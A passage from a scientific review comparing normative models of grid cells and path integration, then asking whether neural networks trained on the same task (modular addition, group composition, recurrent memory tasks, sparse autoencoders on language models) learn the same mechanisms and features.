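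Take three positions and two possible codes. In code A, two positions have identical activity, and the squared distance from each of them to the third is 4. In code B, all three squared distances are 2. A linear loss favours A, because its distances add up to 8 rather than 6. With σ = 1, the separation losses are

A: 1 + e⁻² + e⁻² ≈ 1.27

B: e⁻¹ + e⁻¹ + e⁻¹ ≈ 1.10

The nonlinear loss therefore favours B, which is the only code that distinguishes all three positions.

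When neurons are scarce, the four combinations have these best codes:

| | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear loss | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear loss | Cells with several randomly placed fields | Several grid modules |

A nonlinear loss favors identifying each position by a combination of cells, as the rings in the corridor do. But making those cells share a lattice helps only when the network must perform path integration, and otherwise makes the code worse.

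Adding path integration while keeping the nonlinear loss fixed changes the code from scattered fields to aligned lattices. This is much more direct evidence linking the lattices to path integration than the centre-surround networks provided.

The table applies only when there are fewer neurons than positions to distinguish. With more neurons than positions, place cells are best in all four cases. The wave argument helps explain why, since a code with N neurons can use almost N/2 waves, and enough waves can add up to a single narrow bump. The update rule then no longer forces the maps to repeat. In *Actionable Neural Representations*, adding neurons first increased the number of modules. Together, the two results suggest that several modules are best only when there are enough neurons for more than one module but too few for a cell at every position.

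A limited number of neurons is therefore a separate requirement, although the review's abstract does not list it. A real brain could plausibly meet it. Dorrell and Whittington put the number of grid cells in a rat in the tens of thousands, and distinguishing positions 1 cm apart in just one 2.2 m arena would take 48,400 place cells, one for each position.

### How the models compare

Compared on the four properties of real grid cells, the models differ mainly in whether they form several modules and whether they have conjunctive cells, which respond to heading as well as position. In the table, "by hand" means the designers imposed the property.

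| Model | Hexagonal lattice | Module with shared orientation | Several modules | Conjunctive cells | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dordek and colleagues, no movement | Yes | No | Only from box effects | No | Centre-surround target |
| Sorscher and colleagues, recurrent network | Yes, with suitable settings | Yes | No | Not reported | Centre-surround target |
| Pettersen and colleagues, no movement | Yes | No | No | No | Range over which distances matter |
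| Pettersen and colleagues, path integration | Yes | Yes | No | Not reported | Range over which distances matter |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | By hand | Not reported | Gaussian target, blocks of units |
| Dorrell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | One matrix per step, frequency band |
| Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, self-supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | One matrix per step, three losses |
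| Continuous attractor networks | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some versions | By hand | Connections between neurons |

The two models that develop several modules on their own cannot produce conjunctive cells because they put the effect of each movement into a separate matrix, whereas in a brain, neurons have to carry the velocity signal. Ordinary recurrent networks receive velocity through their units, but no one has reported that they use conjunctive grid cells to update position. Continuous attractor networks have the right update mechanism because their designers wired it in.

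Recent work derives some of the results in the table from other requirements. *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing is explained by a neural sequence* shows that if every sequence of active cells must correspond to a unique movement, the best code is a single hexagonal module. Dorrell and Whittington consider this argument elegant but object that it treats neurons as either on or off and divides space into discrete pieces. A referee of their review disputed both points. Dorrell and Whittington then accepted that the neurons need not be discrete, but maintained that the argument depends only on where each neuron is active. The argument also has difficulty explaining codes with several modules.

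In *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025) produce separate modules by adding smooth gradients to an attractor network, without optimising a code. Dorrell and Whittington say the predicted spacings also seem to match measurements well, even though the ratio between successive spacings is not constant. Recording several modules at once is difficult, so the experimental data are not yet good enough to settle which pattern of spacings is correct.

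### Has the field settled?

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that "the field has settled on a consistent set of normative theories", meaning theories that explain a code as the best solution to some problem. In their account, grid cells encode position accurately, support path integration and stay within biological limits such as low, nonnegative firing rates. Some of the models optimise waves directly and others train networks, and they use different losses, targets and update rules. Even so, those that combine all three requirements repeatedly produce aligned hexagonal lattices.

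Researchers agree less about the exact requirements. Dorrell and Whittington acknowledge that the necessary biological constraints are still unclear, especially for ordinary recurrent networks. For example, Dorrell and colleagues found nonnegativity essential for grid cells, but they note that a 2021 model by Gao and colleagues places this constraint on the readout weights and can produce grid cells even without it. They suspect that the distance-preserving condition explains the difference but are not sure. In experiments by Pettersen and colleagues, hexagons appeared when the capacity term used the sum of the firing rates but not when it used the sum of their squares, and no one has explained why.

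The explanation for several modules has even narrower support. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution. Both use the separation loss that Dorrell and colleagues introduced, and Dorrell and Whittington worked on one of them. A referee suggested that if accurate coding and path integration already explain one module, the others might exist for a different reason. Dorrell and Whittington replied that their explanation is the simplest available and that they know of no other account of what the modules might do. The gradient model shows how modules could form but does not explain their function, so it is compatible with either view.

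Another referee objected that the review at times reads like an argument for path integration rather than a neutral survey, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed to say openly that they are making a case. Huber, by contrast, proposes in *A memory model of rodent spatial navigation* that grid cells are non-spatial and that the part of the brain containing them is mainly for memory. Calling the matter "settled" is therefore fair within one research programme but too strong for the field as a whole.

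The models also leave out features of real grid cells. According to one referee, several experiments found that a cell's peak firing rate varies systematically from one field to another, whereas an ideal module repeats exactly. Dorrell and Whittington accept that this variation has no obvious role in their account. The referee added that the models reproduce grid cells well but leave out border cells, head-direction cells and other neurons that contribute to path integration.

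Three-dimensional movement is a harder test for the 2022 theory, which predicts regular lattices, whereas recordings show irregularly arranged fields. Dorrell and colleagues suggested that animals' three-dimensional navigation is suboptimal. This is possible, but the theory becomes difficult to refute if researchers attribute its failed predictions to flaws in the animals' navigation. In 2026, Dorrell and Whittington pointed instead to new work by Qi and Yartsev, which they say explains the three-dimensional cells as a sequence of two-dimensional projections.

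Hindsight also affects all of these models, because their designers already knew about hexagons and modules. The best match so far that nobody was aiming for is the angle between modules. Dorrell and colleagues calculate that one lattice should be rotated relative to another by a small angle, usually between 3 and 8 degrees, to keep the two from repeating together. They found many such offsets in recordings that Stensola and colleagues published in 2012, although they call their analysis rudimentary. Dorrell and Whittington say that measurements Lykken and colleagues released in 2025 also agree with the prediction.

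## Does the same firing pattern mean the same computation?

A rate map shows where a unit is active, but not what the network would lose without it. A hexagonal unit might add up the animal's movements, or it might only receive a position that other units have already computed. In a trained network, researchers can tell the difference by silencing the unit and measuring how much worse the network gets at tracking position. These experiments suggest that grid units often matter less than one would expect from their maps.

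### Which units does the network need?

Schøyen and colleagues ran such a test in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*. They used the design that had produced hexagons for Sorscher's group, with 4,096 recurrent ReLU units and a DoS target. They trained the network in three identical boxes, each with the model place cells at different random positions.

To sort the units into types, Schøyen and colleagues rotated each rate map against itself through a full turn and recorded the correlation at every angle. Units with similar correlation curves formed 18 clusters. Three of these contained band-like units, which fire in parallel stripes across the floor, and the stripes in the three clusters ran at about 60 degrees to each other. The three clusters had 604 units in total. For comparison, the researchers took the 604 units with the highest grid scores. Only 56 units were in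 both groups, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance.

They silenced units ten at a time by setting all of each unit's incoming weights to zero. They measured the position error at the last of the 20 steps in each walk, when errors have had the most time to build up, and repeated the procedure 30 times.

Removing high-scoring grid units did about as much damage as removing units at random. Removing band units raised the error much faster, and without 200 of them the network could hardly path integrate.

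The comparison with randomly chosen units is not entirely neutral. About 23% of the network's units were silent everywhere, so removing about 23 of a random hundred has no effect. A random hundred also includes about 15 band units, compared with about 9 in a hundred high-scoring grid units. Some of the damage in both cases may therefore come from losing band units.

A faulty integrator makes a new mistake at every step, so its error should grow during the walk. But when Schøyen and colleagues removed 100 grid units, the error stayed almost constant from step to step. They suggest that the grid units mainly help convert the network's position estimate into place-cell activity. This fits the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, in which hexagons arise from reconstructing the target.

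The joint activity of the band units also formed a torus, the shape that Gardner and colleagues found in the activity of real grid cells. The torus appeared in all three environments and broke up when the researchers removed 200 band units. The activity of the high-scoring grid units formed no simple shape, so anyone who looked only for a torus would have found it in the band units instead.

Pettersen's group obtained a similar result without a place-cell target. In *Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration*, a recurrent network trained to preserve distances developed both hexagonal and band-like units. The researchers cut the velocity inputs to selected groups of units, a more specific test than silencing the units. The higher a group's grid scores, the less it contributed to path integration. The division of labour therefore does not depend on the DoS target, although the two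 studies share several authors.

By contrast, Redman, Acosta and colleagues found in *Not so griddy* (2024) that grid units did matter to performance. They trained five networks on the standard task and removed the units with the highest grid, border or band scores. In all three cases, the error rose significantly more than when they removed random units.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups chose their units. In Redman and colleagues' networks, units with high band or border scores also had some hexagonal structure, so ranking units by one score does not cleanly separate the types. Training in three environments may also have changed how Schøyen and colleagues' network divided the work among its units. Both groups agree that band units are important. It is less certain whether a network can work without its grid units, and this probably depends on the network.

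### Two rings that carry the position

*Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traced how information flows through a trained network by cutting the connections between groups of units. Velocity first reaches the band units. Band and grid units then integrate it together, and the grid units output the location.

Dorrell and Whittington give a simpler reading of this work, in which the network splits one two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones. Take a set of band units whose stripes have the same direction and spacing but different shifts. One can arrange them in a ring, on which a bump of activity marks how far the animal is through the current stripe. A second set, with stripes in another direction, forms a second ring. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the positions of the two bumps, measured as angles, a step Δx changes them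 by

θ₁ → θ₁ + k₁·Δx

θ₂ → θ₂ + k₂·Δx

where k₁ and k₂ are the wave vectors of the two sets of stripes.

Suppose the stripes repeat every 60 cm, with k₁ pointing east and k₂ pointing 60 degrees north of east. A 15 cm step east moves the first bump 90 degrees around its ring and the second bump 45 degrees. A 15 cm step north leaves the first bump where it is and moves the second by about 78 degrees. Each ring needs only one input, which is how far the animal has moved in that ring's direction.

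The two angles are enough to build a hexagonal map. The vector k₂ − k₁ has the same length as the other two and points 60 degrees away from k₂, so the sum

cos θ₁ + cos θ₂ + cos(θ₂ − θ₁)

is the standard formula for a grid cell. A third set of band units with the right stripes could supply the last term, and Schøyen and colleagues did find three sets. A grid unit then only has to add up one band unit from each set.

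The rings also account for the torus, without any grid units. Each of the two bumps can be anywhere on its circle regardless of where the other is, so the possible pairs of positions form a torus.

According to Dorrell and Whittington, the hexagons then appear because the training loss rewards them. If the grid units only serve to lower that loss, removing them should leave path integration intact, which is what Schøyen and colleagues found. But Chu and colleagues themselves describe band and grid units as integrating together, which would better explain why removing grid units hurt performance in Redman and colleagues' networks.

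### The circuit proposed for the brain

In a continuous attractor network, such as the one in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, the grid cells themselves hold the animal's estimate of its position, and heading-tuned grid cells update it through their shifted connections. Silencing the grid cells would erase that estimate.

Several kinds of evidence support this circuit. Theorists proposed a one-dimensional version in the 1990s to explain how animals keep track of their heading, and experimenters later confirmed it in the fruit fly. Mammals have grid cells tuned to heading, and the connections estimated from spike timing show the predicted shift. In the main rival model, each grid pattern comes from interference between two rhythms inside a single cell. Dorrell and Whittington say this model cannot explain the heading-tuned cells.

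Lesions of the medial entorhinal cortex also impair path integration, and mice with mutations that model Alzheimer's disease have both disrupted grid cells and poorer path integration. These results do not distinguish the two circuits very well. Lesions and mutations affect many cells besides grid cells, and losing only the grid cells would hurt navigation even if they were just the output of a band-cell integrator.

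The same ambiguity affects recordings from moving animals. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* reports that mouse grid cells accurately follow the animal's movement when it navigates by sensing its own motion, even though they switch between reference frames. Cells that integrate movement should show this pattern, but so should cells that receive the result from an integrator elsewhere.

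*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports that when a mouse ran on a wheel, its grid-cell activity mostly moved in one direction around a torus, although the mouse stayed in place. This supports the idea that grid cells integrate the animal's own movement. The researchers then decoded the two angles that specify a point on the torus, and each angle formed stripes when plotted across an open floor.

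Any grid module should produce these stripes, because two angles specify a position on the torus however the cells encode it. The stripes therefore don't favor the two-ring account. The two-ring network uses separate units for each angle, whereas every cell in a grid module depends on both. To find out which arrangement the brain uses, researchers have to examine the properties of individual cells and their connections.

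The shifted connections are the best evidence for the attractor circuit, because they concern the mechanism itself. Chu and colleagues nevertheless propose that band cells drive grid cells in the brain too, and experimenters have reported band cells in the entorhinal cortex. Schøyen and colleagues suggest silencing particular cell types in animals and testing the animals' path integration. If the tests showed no effect, the result would be hard to interpret, because other neurons might quickly compensate.

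Dorrell and Whittington conclude that brains and ordinary trained networks seem to use "fundamentally different path-integration mechanisms", and they regard the discrepancy as unresolved. If they are right, these networks have converged with brains on a firing pattern but not on an algorithm. Other trained networks, such as the one in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, don't have the firing pattern either.

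### Tracking more than one agent

Redman and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a network has to track two agents at once, such as an animal and a competitor. Their network received both agents' headings and speeds. Each target place cell's activity was the sum of its responses to the two agents, so the target encoded their positions but not which agent was at which position.

This task is harder, but the networks did fairly well. On nearly half of 5,000 test walks, the error was below the 10 cm limit that Schaeffer and colleagues used for a single agent. The limit is stricter here because the error combines the errors in both agents' positions. If each estimate is off by 7 cm, the combined error is √(7² + 7²), or 9.9 cm.

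The two-agent networks had lower grid scores and higher border and band scores than one-agent networks. Many of their highest-scoring grid units had maps that looked more like honeycombs than like separate firing fields. Their joint activity also showed no clear sign of a torus. Sharing the network between two agents does not seem to explain the difference, since one-agent networks half the size did not develop the same maps.

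Some units responded to the position of one agent relative to the other, and many of these were most active when the agents were close together. Removing the relative-position units did more damage than removing the top grid, border or band units. The networks had developed a code suited to the new task instead of running two copies of the old one.

Redman and colleagues also tested each kind of network on the other's task. The one-agent networks had an error of about 1 m when they had to track two agents, and further training helped much only if it could change the recurrent weights. The two-agent networks tracked a single agent to within 10 cm without further training. Their grid scores changed little when the second agent was removed, so they could do the original task accurately with weaker grid units.

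The new task also required a new target, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Redman and colleagues did keep the target's average near zero, as the theory of hexagons requires. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to animals. The researchers know of no direct evidence that brains path integrate two agents at once, although they cite a brain-imaging study in which people with weaker grid-like signals did better at a task involving others.

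### Predicting recordings from real neurons

Researchers also compare networks with brains by using a network's units to predict the activity of recorded neurons, usually with linear regression. For each neuron, they fit a weighted sum of the units to its activity in part of the data and test the prediction on the rest. Nayebi and colleagues (2021) applied this method to recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex. They reported that networks trained to path integrate predicted a mouse's neurons almost as well as recordings from other mice did.

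At first sight, this is much stronger evidence than a few hexagonal maps, because it covers neurons with irregular maps too. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a network can score well simply because it gives the regression many different patterns to combine. They measure this variety with the participation ratio, also known as effective dimensionality:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the network's activity along one principal component, and the sums run over all the components. If four components each have a variance of 1, the ratio is 4² / 4 = 4. If three components have variances of 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 12² / 102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation lies along one component.

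A module of ideal grid cells has a low ratio because all its maps are mixtures of the same six patterns, the sine and cosine parts of three waves. If the cells' phases are evenly spread, these patterns have equal variance, so the ratio is 6 whether the module has a hundred cells or ten thousand. Three such modules with different spacings would reach only 18. A model made of a few grid modules would therefore predict irregular neurons poorly, even if its path-integration circuit were identical to the brain's.

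Schaeffer and colleagues found that, in the models Nayebi and colleagues had tested, the prediction score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the participation ratio. Going from 3 to 30 effective dimensions therefore improved the score by about as much as going from 30 to 300.

Two independent groups found the same kind of relationship elsewhere. Elmoznino and Bonner (2022) compared image-processing networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, and Tuckute and colleagues (2022) compared audio networks with brain scans of people listening to sounds. The species, brain regions and recording methods differed, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of the mouse data.

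The relationship still does not prove that high scores are misleading. Entorhinal activity may have many dimensions, in which case a good model should too. Extra patterns can also worsen predictions on new data by letting the regression fit noise. The participation ratio is also only a rough guide to what a regression can use. In the example with variances of 10, 1 and 1, the regression can use all three patterns if it can give the two weak ones large weights.

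Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that larger networks, trained on more data, may be more likely to contain some combination of patterns that predicts almost any recording. They acknowledge that this would be hard to prove.

Theory shows that a network can predict another system's activity well without sharing its mechanism. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Canatar and colleagues (2023) worked out that the quality of the prediction depends on how the network's variance is distributed across its components and how this distribution relates to the activity being predicted. The calculation doesn't require the two systems to work in the same way.

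Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested how well regression can identify the network that generated the data when that network is among the candidates. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the results as poor. This is a serious problem for studies of the brain, where the correct model is probably not among the candidates.

Ideal grid and band cells show how regression can fail to tell two mechanisms apart. Three sets of band cells, with stripes 60 degrees apart and evenly spread phases, contain the same six patterns as a grid module with the same waves. Every grid cell is therefore a weighted sum of band cells, and vice versa. Regression would predict each group perfectly from the other, even if the band cells did all the integration and the grid cells did none. The match would not be exact in a brain, because real firing rates cannot be negative.

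## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same mechanism and features?

In grid networks, researchers mostly infer the mechanism by silencing units or cutting connections. With simpler tasks, they can often work out the calculation from the weights, which lets them check more directly whether two networks use the same one. The most studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Adding a step to a position on a ring is the same operation, so modular addition is a simpler task related to path integration.

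### Two ways to add on a circle

On a clock, 10 + 3 = 1. A network can compute this by treating each hour as 30 degrees of rotation. Ten becomes 300 degrees and three becomes 90. They add up to 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, or one o'clock.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. Earlier researchers had found it in a small transformer, the type of network used for language models. The network stores each number a as a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. It then combines the two points by multiplying their coordinates:

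cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

Zhong and colleagues also found networks that use a different method, which they named the pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. Here are four sums that all equal 1 on a clock:

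| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Angle of the midpoint | Midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 330° and 60° | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 4 + 9 | 120° and 270° | 195° | 0.26 |

All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and ReLU units can easily compute those. The resulting score is approximately

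|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the two numbers are opposite each other, this distance is zero and the midpoint doesn't determine their sum. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

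### What decides between the clock and the pizza?

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. They varied the strength of attention, the part of a transformer that weights its inputs according to their content and can therefore multiply them together. Networks tended to learn the pizza algorithm when attention was weak and the clock algorithm when it was strong, with a sharp transition in between. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock algorithm.

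To classify the networks, the researchers measured how much the score for the correct answer depended on the difference between the two inputs. Their measure runs from 0, when the difference explains all the variation in that score, to 1, when it explains none. A typical pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical clock network 0.85. When they restricted the pizza network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

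Most of the networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others arranged them in shapes such as lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

Even the difference between the clock and the pizza is disputed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined groups of neurons that respond to the same circle. The input to each neuron was roughly one wave in a plus another in b:

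cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If φ = φ′ in every neuron, the group's activity forms a disc, like the midpoints in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases are independent, it forms a torus. The team found the disc in one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and in hundreds of newly trained networks. The torus appeared in networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

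Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm. They have strong evidence that the networks share a disc-shaped geometry, but the disc is in the first hidden layer, whereas Zhong and colleagues measured outputs and gradients. Networks can share a representation in one layer and use it differently in the next, so the differences in the outputs could still reflect different algorithms.

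### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another group is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A representation of a group assigns each operation a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. The building blocks of representations are called irreducible representations. For modular addition, they include rotations of a circle at different frequencies.

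In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used such tasks to test the universality hypothesis. They proposed that a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. They reported finding this algorithm in networks with two architectures trained on seven groups. But when they trained 50 networks on rearrangements of five objects, changing only the seed, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. They took their results as evidence for what they called weak universality, in which networks share a family of solutions, and against strong universality, in which networks learn the same features and circuits.

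In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found that nearly all neurons responded to cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, the 24 rearrangements that put object 5 first form one block. In a neuron that detects this block, the contributions from the two inputs cancel exactly when their product belongs to the block. The network identifies the answer by combining many of these tests. Stander, Yu and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

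Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits a coset mechanism equally well. In one of their interventions on 128 networks, replacing ReLU with the absolute value left accuracy at 100% and reduced the loss, which they say the matrix account does not predict. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) makes this test look less specific, because it reports that modular-addition networks also keep working perfectly when a broad class of other nonlinearities replaces ReLU after training.

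Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a more serious problem with the interventions. The results went in the same direction on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, so passing the tests was only weak evidence for the explanation.

Wu and colleagues showed that both groups had noticed real properties of single neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In their account, each representation rearranges a small set of vectors stored in the weights. The account also helps explain which features networks learn. Two of the representations have matrices of the same size, yet networks learn one much more often than the other. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common one and at least 100 for the rarer one.

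They tested each explanation by using it to prove how accurate a network must be, without running all 14,400 input pairs. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the correct answer's score exceeds the others. It then calculates a limit on how much the real network can differ from the idealised one. If the correct answer leads by 5 and the difference cannot exceed 3, the real network must also answer correctly.

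Of 100 networks trained with different seeds, this method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The coset explanation gave no accuracy guarantee for any of them. This doesn't refute the coset explanation, since a looser proof can fail even when the explanation is partly right. Wu and colleagues also found that 45% of the networks departed from the explanation they had proposed themselves. All the networks had the single-neuron properties reported earlier, but only about half had the full circuit, even though all were trained on the same task with the same settings.

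Theory is beginning to explain this mixture of regularity and chance. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron in a two-layer network towards a single irreducible representation. When the order of the operations doesn't matter, as in addition, the random starting weights spread the neurons evenly across the representations. The overall distribution can then be predictable even though the representation each neuron learns is not. In *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), the researcher's choice of how to encode the inputs determines the order in which a network learns the representations.

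### Shared fixed points in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks can also share one aspect of a solution and differ in another. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 30 seeds for each of 96 combinations of architecture, nonlinearity, size and weight penalty.

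One task was to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels, which gives eight possible memories. A typical network stored each memory as a stable fixed point, a state where its activity does not change if no new input arrives. These eight points formed the corners of a cube. Between them were unstable fixed points that directed the activity from one corner to another when an input changed.

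Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks' geometry using several similarity measures, including CKA, and found that the networks grouped by architecture and nonlinearity. In some cases, a trained network was more similar to an untrained one of the same type than to a trained one of another type. They also mapped each network's fixed points and the transitions between them, ignoring the exact shape of the activity. These maps were very similar across architectures.

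The agreement is real but somewhat overstated, because the researchers discarded networks without the most common number of fixed points. They discarded fewer than 10%, but those networks were the most likely to have a different map. The task also makes agreement more likely, since eight stable states are an obvious way to hold eight memories.

Networks can also find other kinds of solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalises each new network if its activity is linearly predictable from that of earlier ones. On a set of classic neuroscience tasks, the later networks kept the information in constantly changing activity instead of stable fixed points. Some of them also did better under difficult conditions that were absent from training. Networks can therefore share fixed points because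 ordinary training favours them, even when the task doesn't require them.

Ordinary training does not always lead to one solution either. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports qualitatively different solutions in networks with identical settings, though the solutions fell into only a handful of classes. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to switch between brain-like rhythms also developed several internal structures for the same task and loss. One feature, the relative independence of the neurons producing the slow theta rhythm, appeared in most runs. Distinguishing common features from accidental ones required training more than one network.

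### Do features recur in language models?

Nobody can read the whole mechanism of a large language model from its weights, so researchers first try to break its activity into features. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network with a large dictionary of directions, each a candidate feature. It is trained to rebuild the model's activity as a sum of a few of these directions.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same language model and text, changing only the random seed. In autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. Features also differed across seeds in two other language models. Autoencoders with a ReLU nonlinearity were more consistent than those using the newer TopK method, which keeps only the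 strongest features.

The language model was the same each time, so it cannot have caused the disagreement. A study that uses autoencoders to test for convergence therefore also has to measure how many features two autoencoders share when trained on the same model. If they share only 30%, two different models that share 25% by this method may be almost as similar as the method can show.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to think that the low overlap makes the problem look worse than it is. The researchers estimated the probability that a feature similar to each one they found would reappear with another seed. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the model's activity and preserve its predictions. Unstable features contributed little individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial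 patterns in the text. Measuring overlap by counting every feature equally therefore gives too much weight to the unimportant ones.

The unstable features still captured some real structure. Two autoencoders can describe the same plane of activity with different pairs of directions, just as the two small networks tracking a loop of four stops had different units but the same geometry. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered the same subspace each time but divided it up differently.

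This supports convergence at the level of subspaces, but not the claim that the tool finds one true list of features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activity rather than a complete inventory of what the model uses.

### Does a network have only one correct explanation?

Several explanations can fit the same network, even when it is tiny and its weights are known. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, examines networks that compute logical functions and are small enough for candidate explanations to be listed exhaustively. The researchers tested these explanations, including ones that contradict each other, with criteria already used in interpretability research. They found that more than one part of a network could qualify as the part that does the calculation, and that what a given part computes could be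 explained in more than one way.

The same unit, with the same activations, can be read as computing two different functions. Suppose its output is high only when both of its inputs are high. It computes AND if high means "true", but OR if high means "false", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. To choose between these readings, a researcher has to know how the rest of the network uses the signal, and sometimes even that leaves more than one possible reading.

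Two research groups can therefore disagree about an algorithm even when their networks are identical, as in the dispute over matrices and cosets, or agree because both use a description general enough to fit very different networks.

### When is a shared algorithm too abstract?

The most ambitious attempt to unify the modular-addition results comes from McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which is also the reason why rings of three and four cells can distinguish twelve positions in a corridor. To add 10 and 3 on a clock, one can work with remainders:

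- Divided by 3, the numbers leave remainders 1 and 0, which add up to 1.
- Divided by 4, they leave remainders 2 and 3, which add up to 5, or 1 after wrapping around.
- The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases is 1.

This doesn't work exactly for 59 because 59 is prime and can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version. Each group of neurons arranges the numbers on a circle at its own frequency and narrows the answer to a region, and several groups together identify the answer. On this view, the clock and the pizza are different ways of carrying out the same plan.

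The evidence covers networks with up to four hidden layers and a wide range of settings. Replacing first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves usually preserved perfect accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts. When the modulus was 66, which has smaller factors, networks tended to learn frequencies that gave exact cosets.

Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable encoding of the inputs were an exception. They used every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59), while the others used a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or a trainable encoding reduces the number so much.

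Part of the abstract description is true almost by definition. If the input to a ReLU neuron is a single wave around a circle, the neuron is active on one unbroken arc, and McCracken and colleagues count any such arc as an approximate coset. The informative claims are that the inputs are waves and that a few frequencies are enough. Either could have been false, because a network could memorise the whole addition table. Zhong and colleagues set some networks aside because their numbers did not form circles, and those networks would be a good further test.

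Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and suggest that networks learn either a universal shape or a linear projection of it. This explains how the disc relates to the torus, but it is too broad, because some projections of the torus discard one of the two inputs, and no network could add using only the other. Their finding that only two shapes appeared in the first layer of the networks they tested is more informative.

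The result of a measurement can also depend on how the network is described. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) counts the independent ways in which small weight changes can alter a modular-addition network's outputs. For a modulus of 11, the count was 1,210 with unrestricted weights but 10 under a more symmetrical description of the same network. For the two smaller moduli with an untrained control, random networks gave the same counts as trained ones, so matching counts are not evidence that networks learned the same thing.

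An abstract description that fits two networks can also leave out differences that affect their behaviour. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their networks to a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two inputs, such as when they were opposite each other on the circle, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Knowing only the plan that the networks share is not enough to predict which one will fail on opposite inputs.

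## Do large models grow more alike as they improve?

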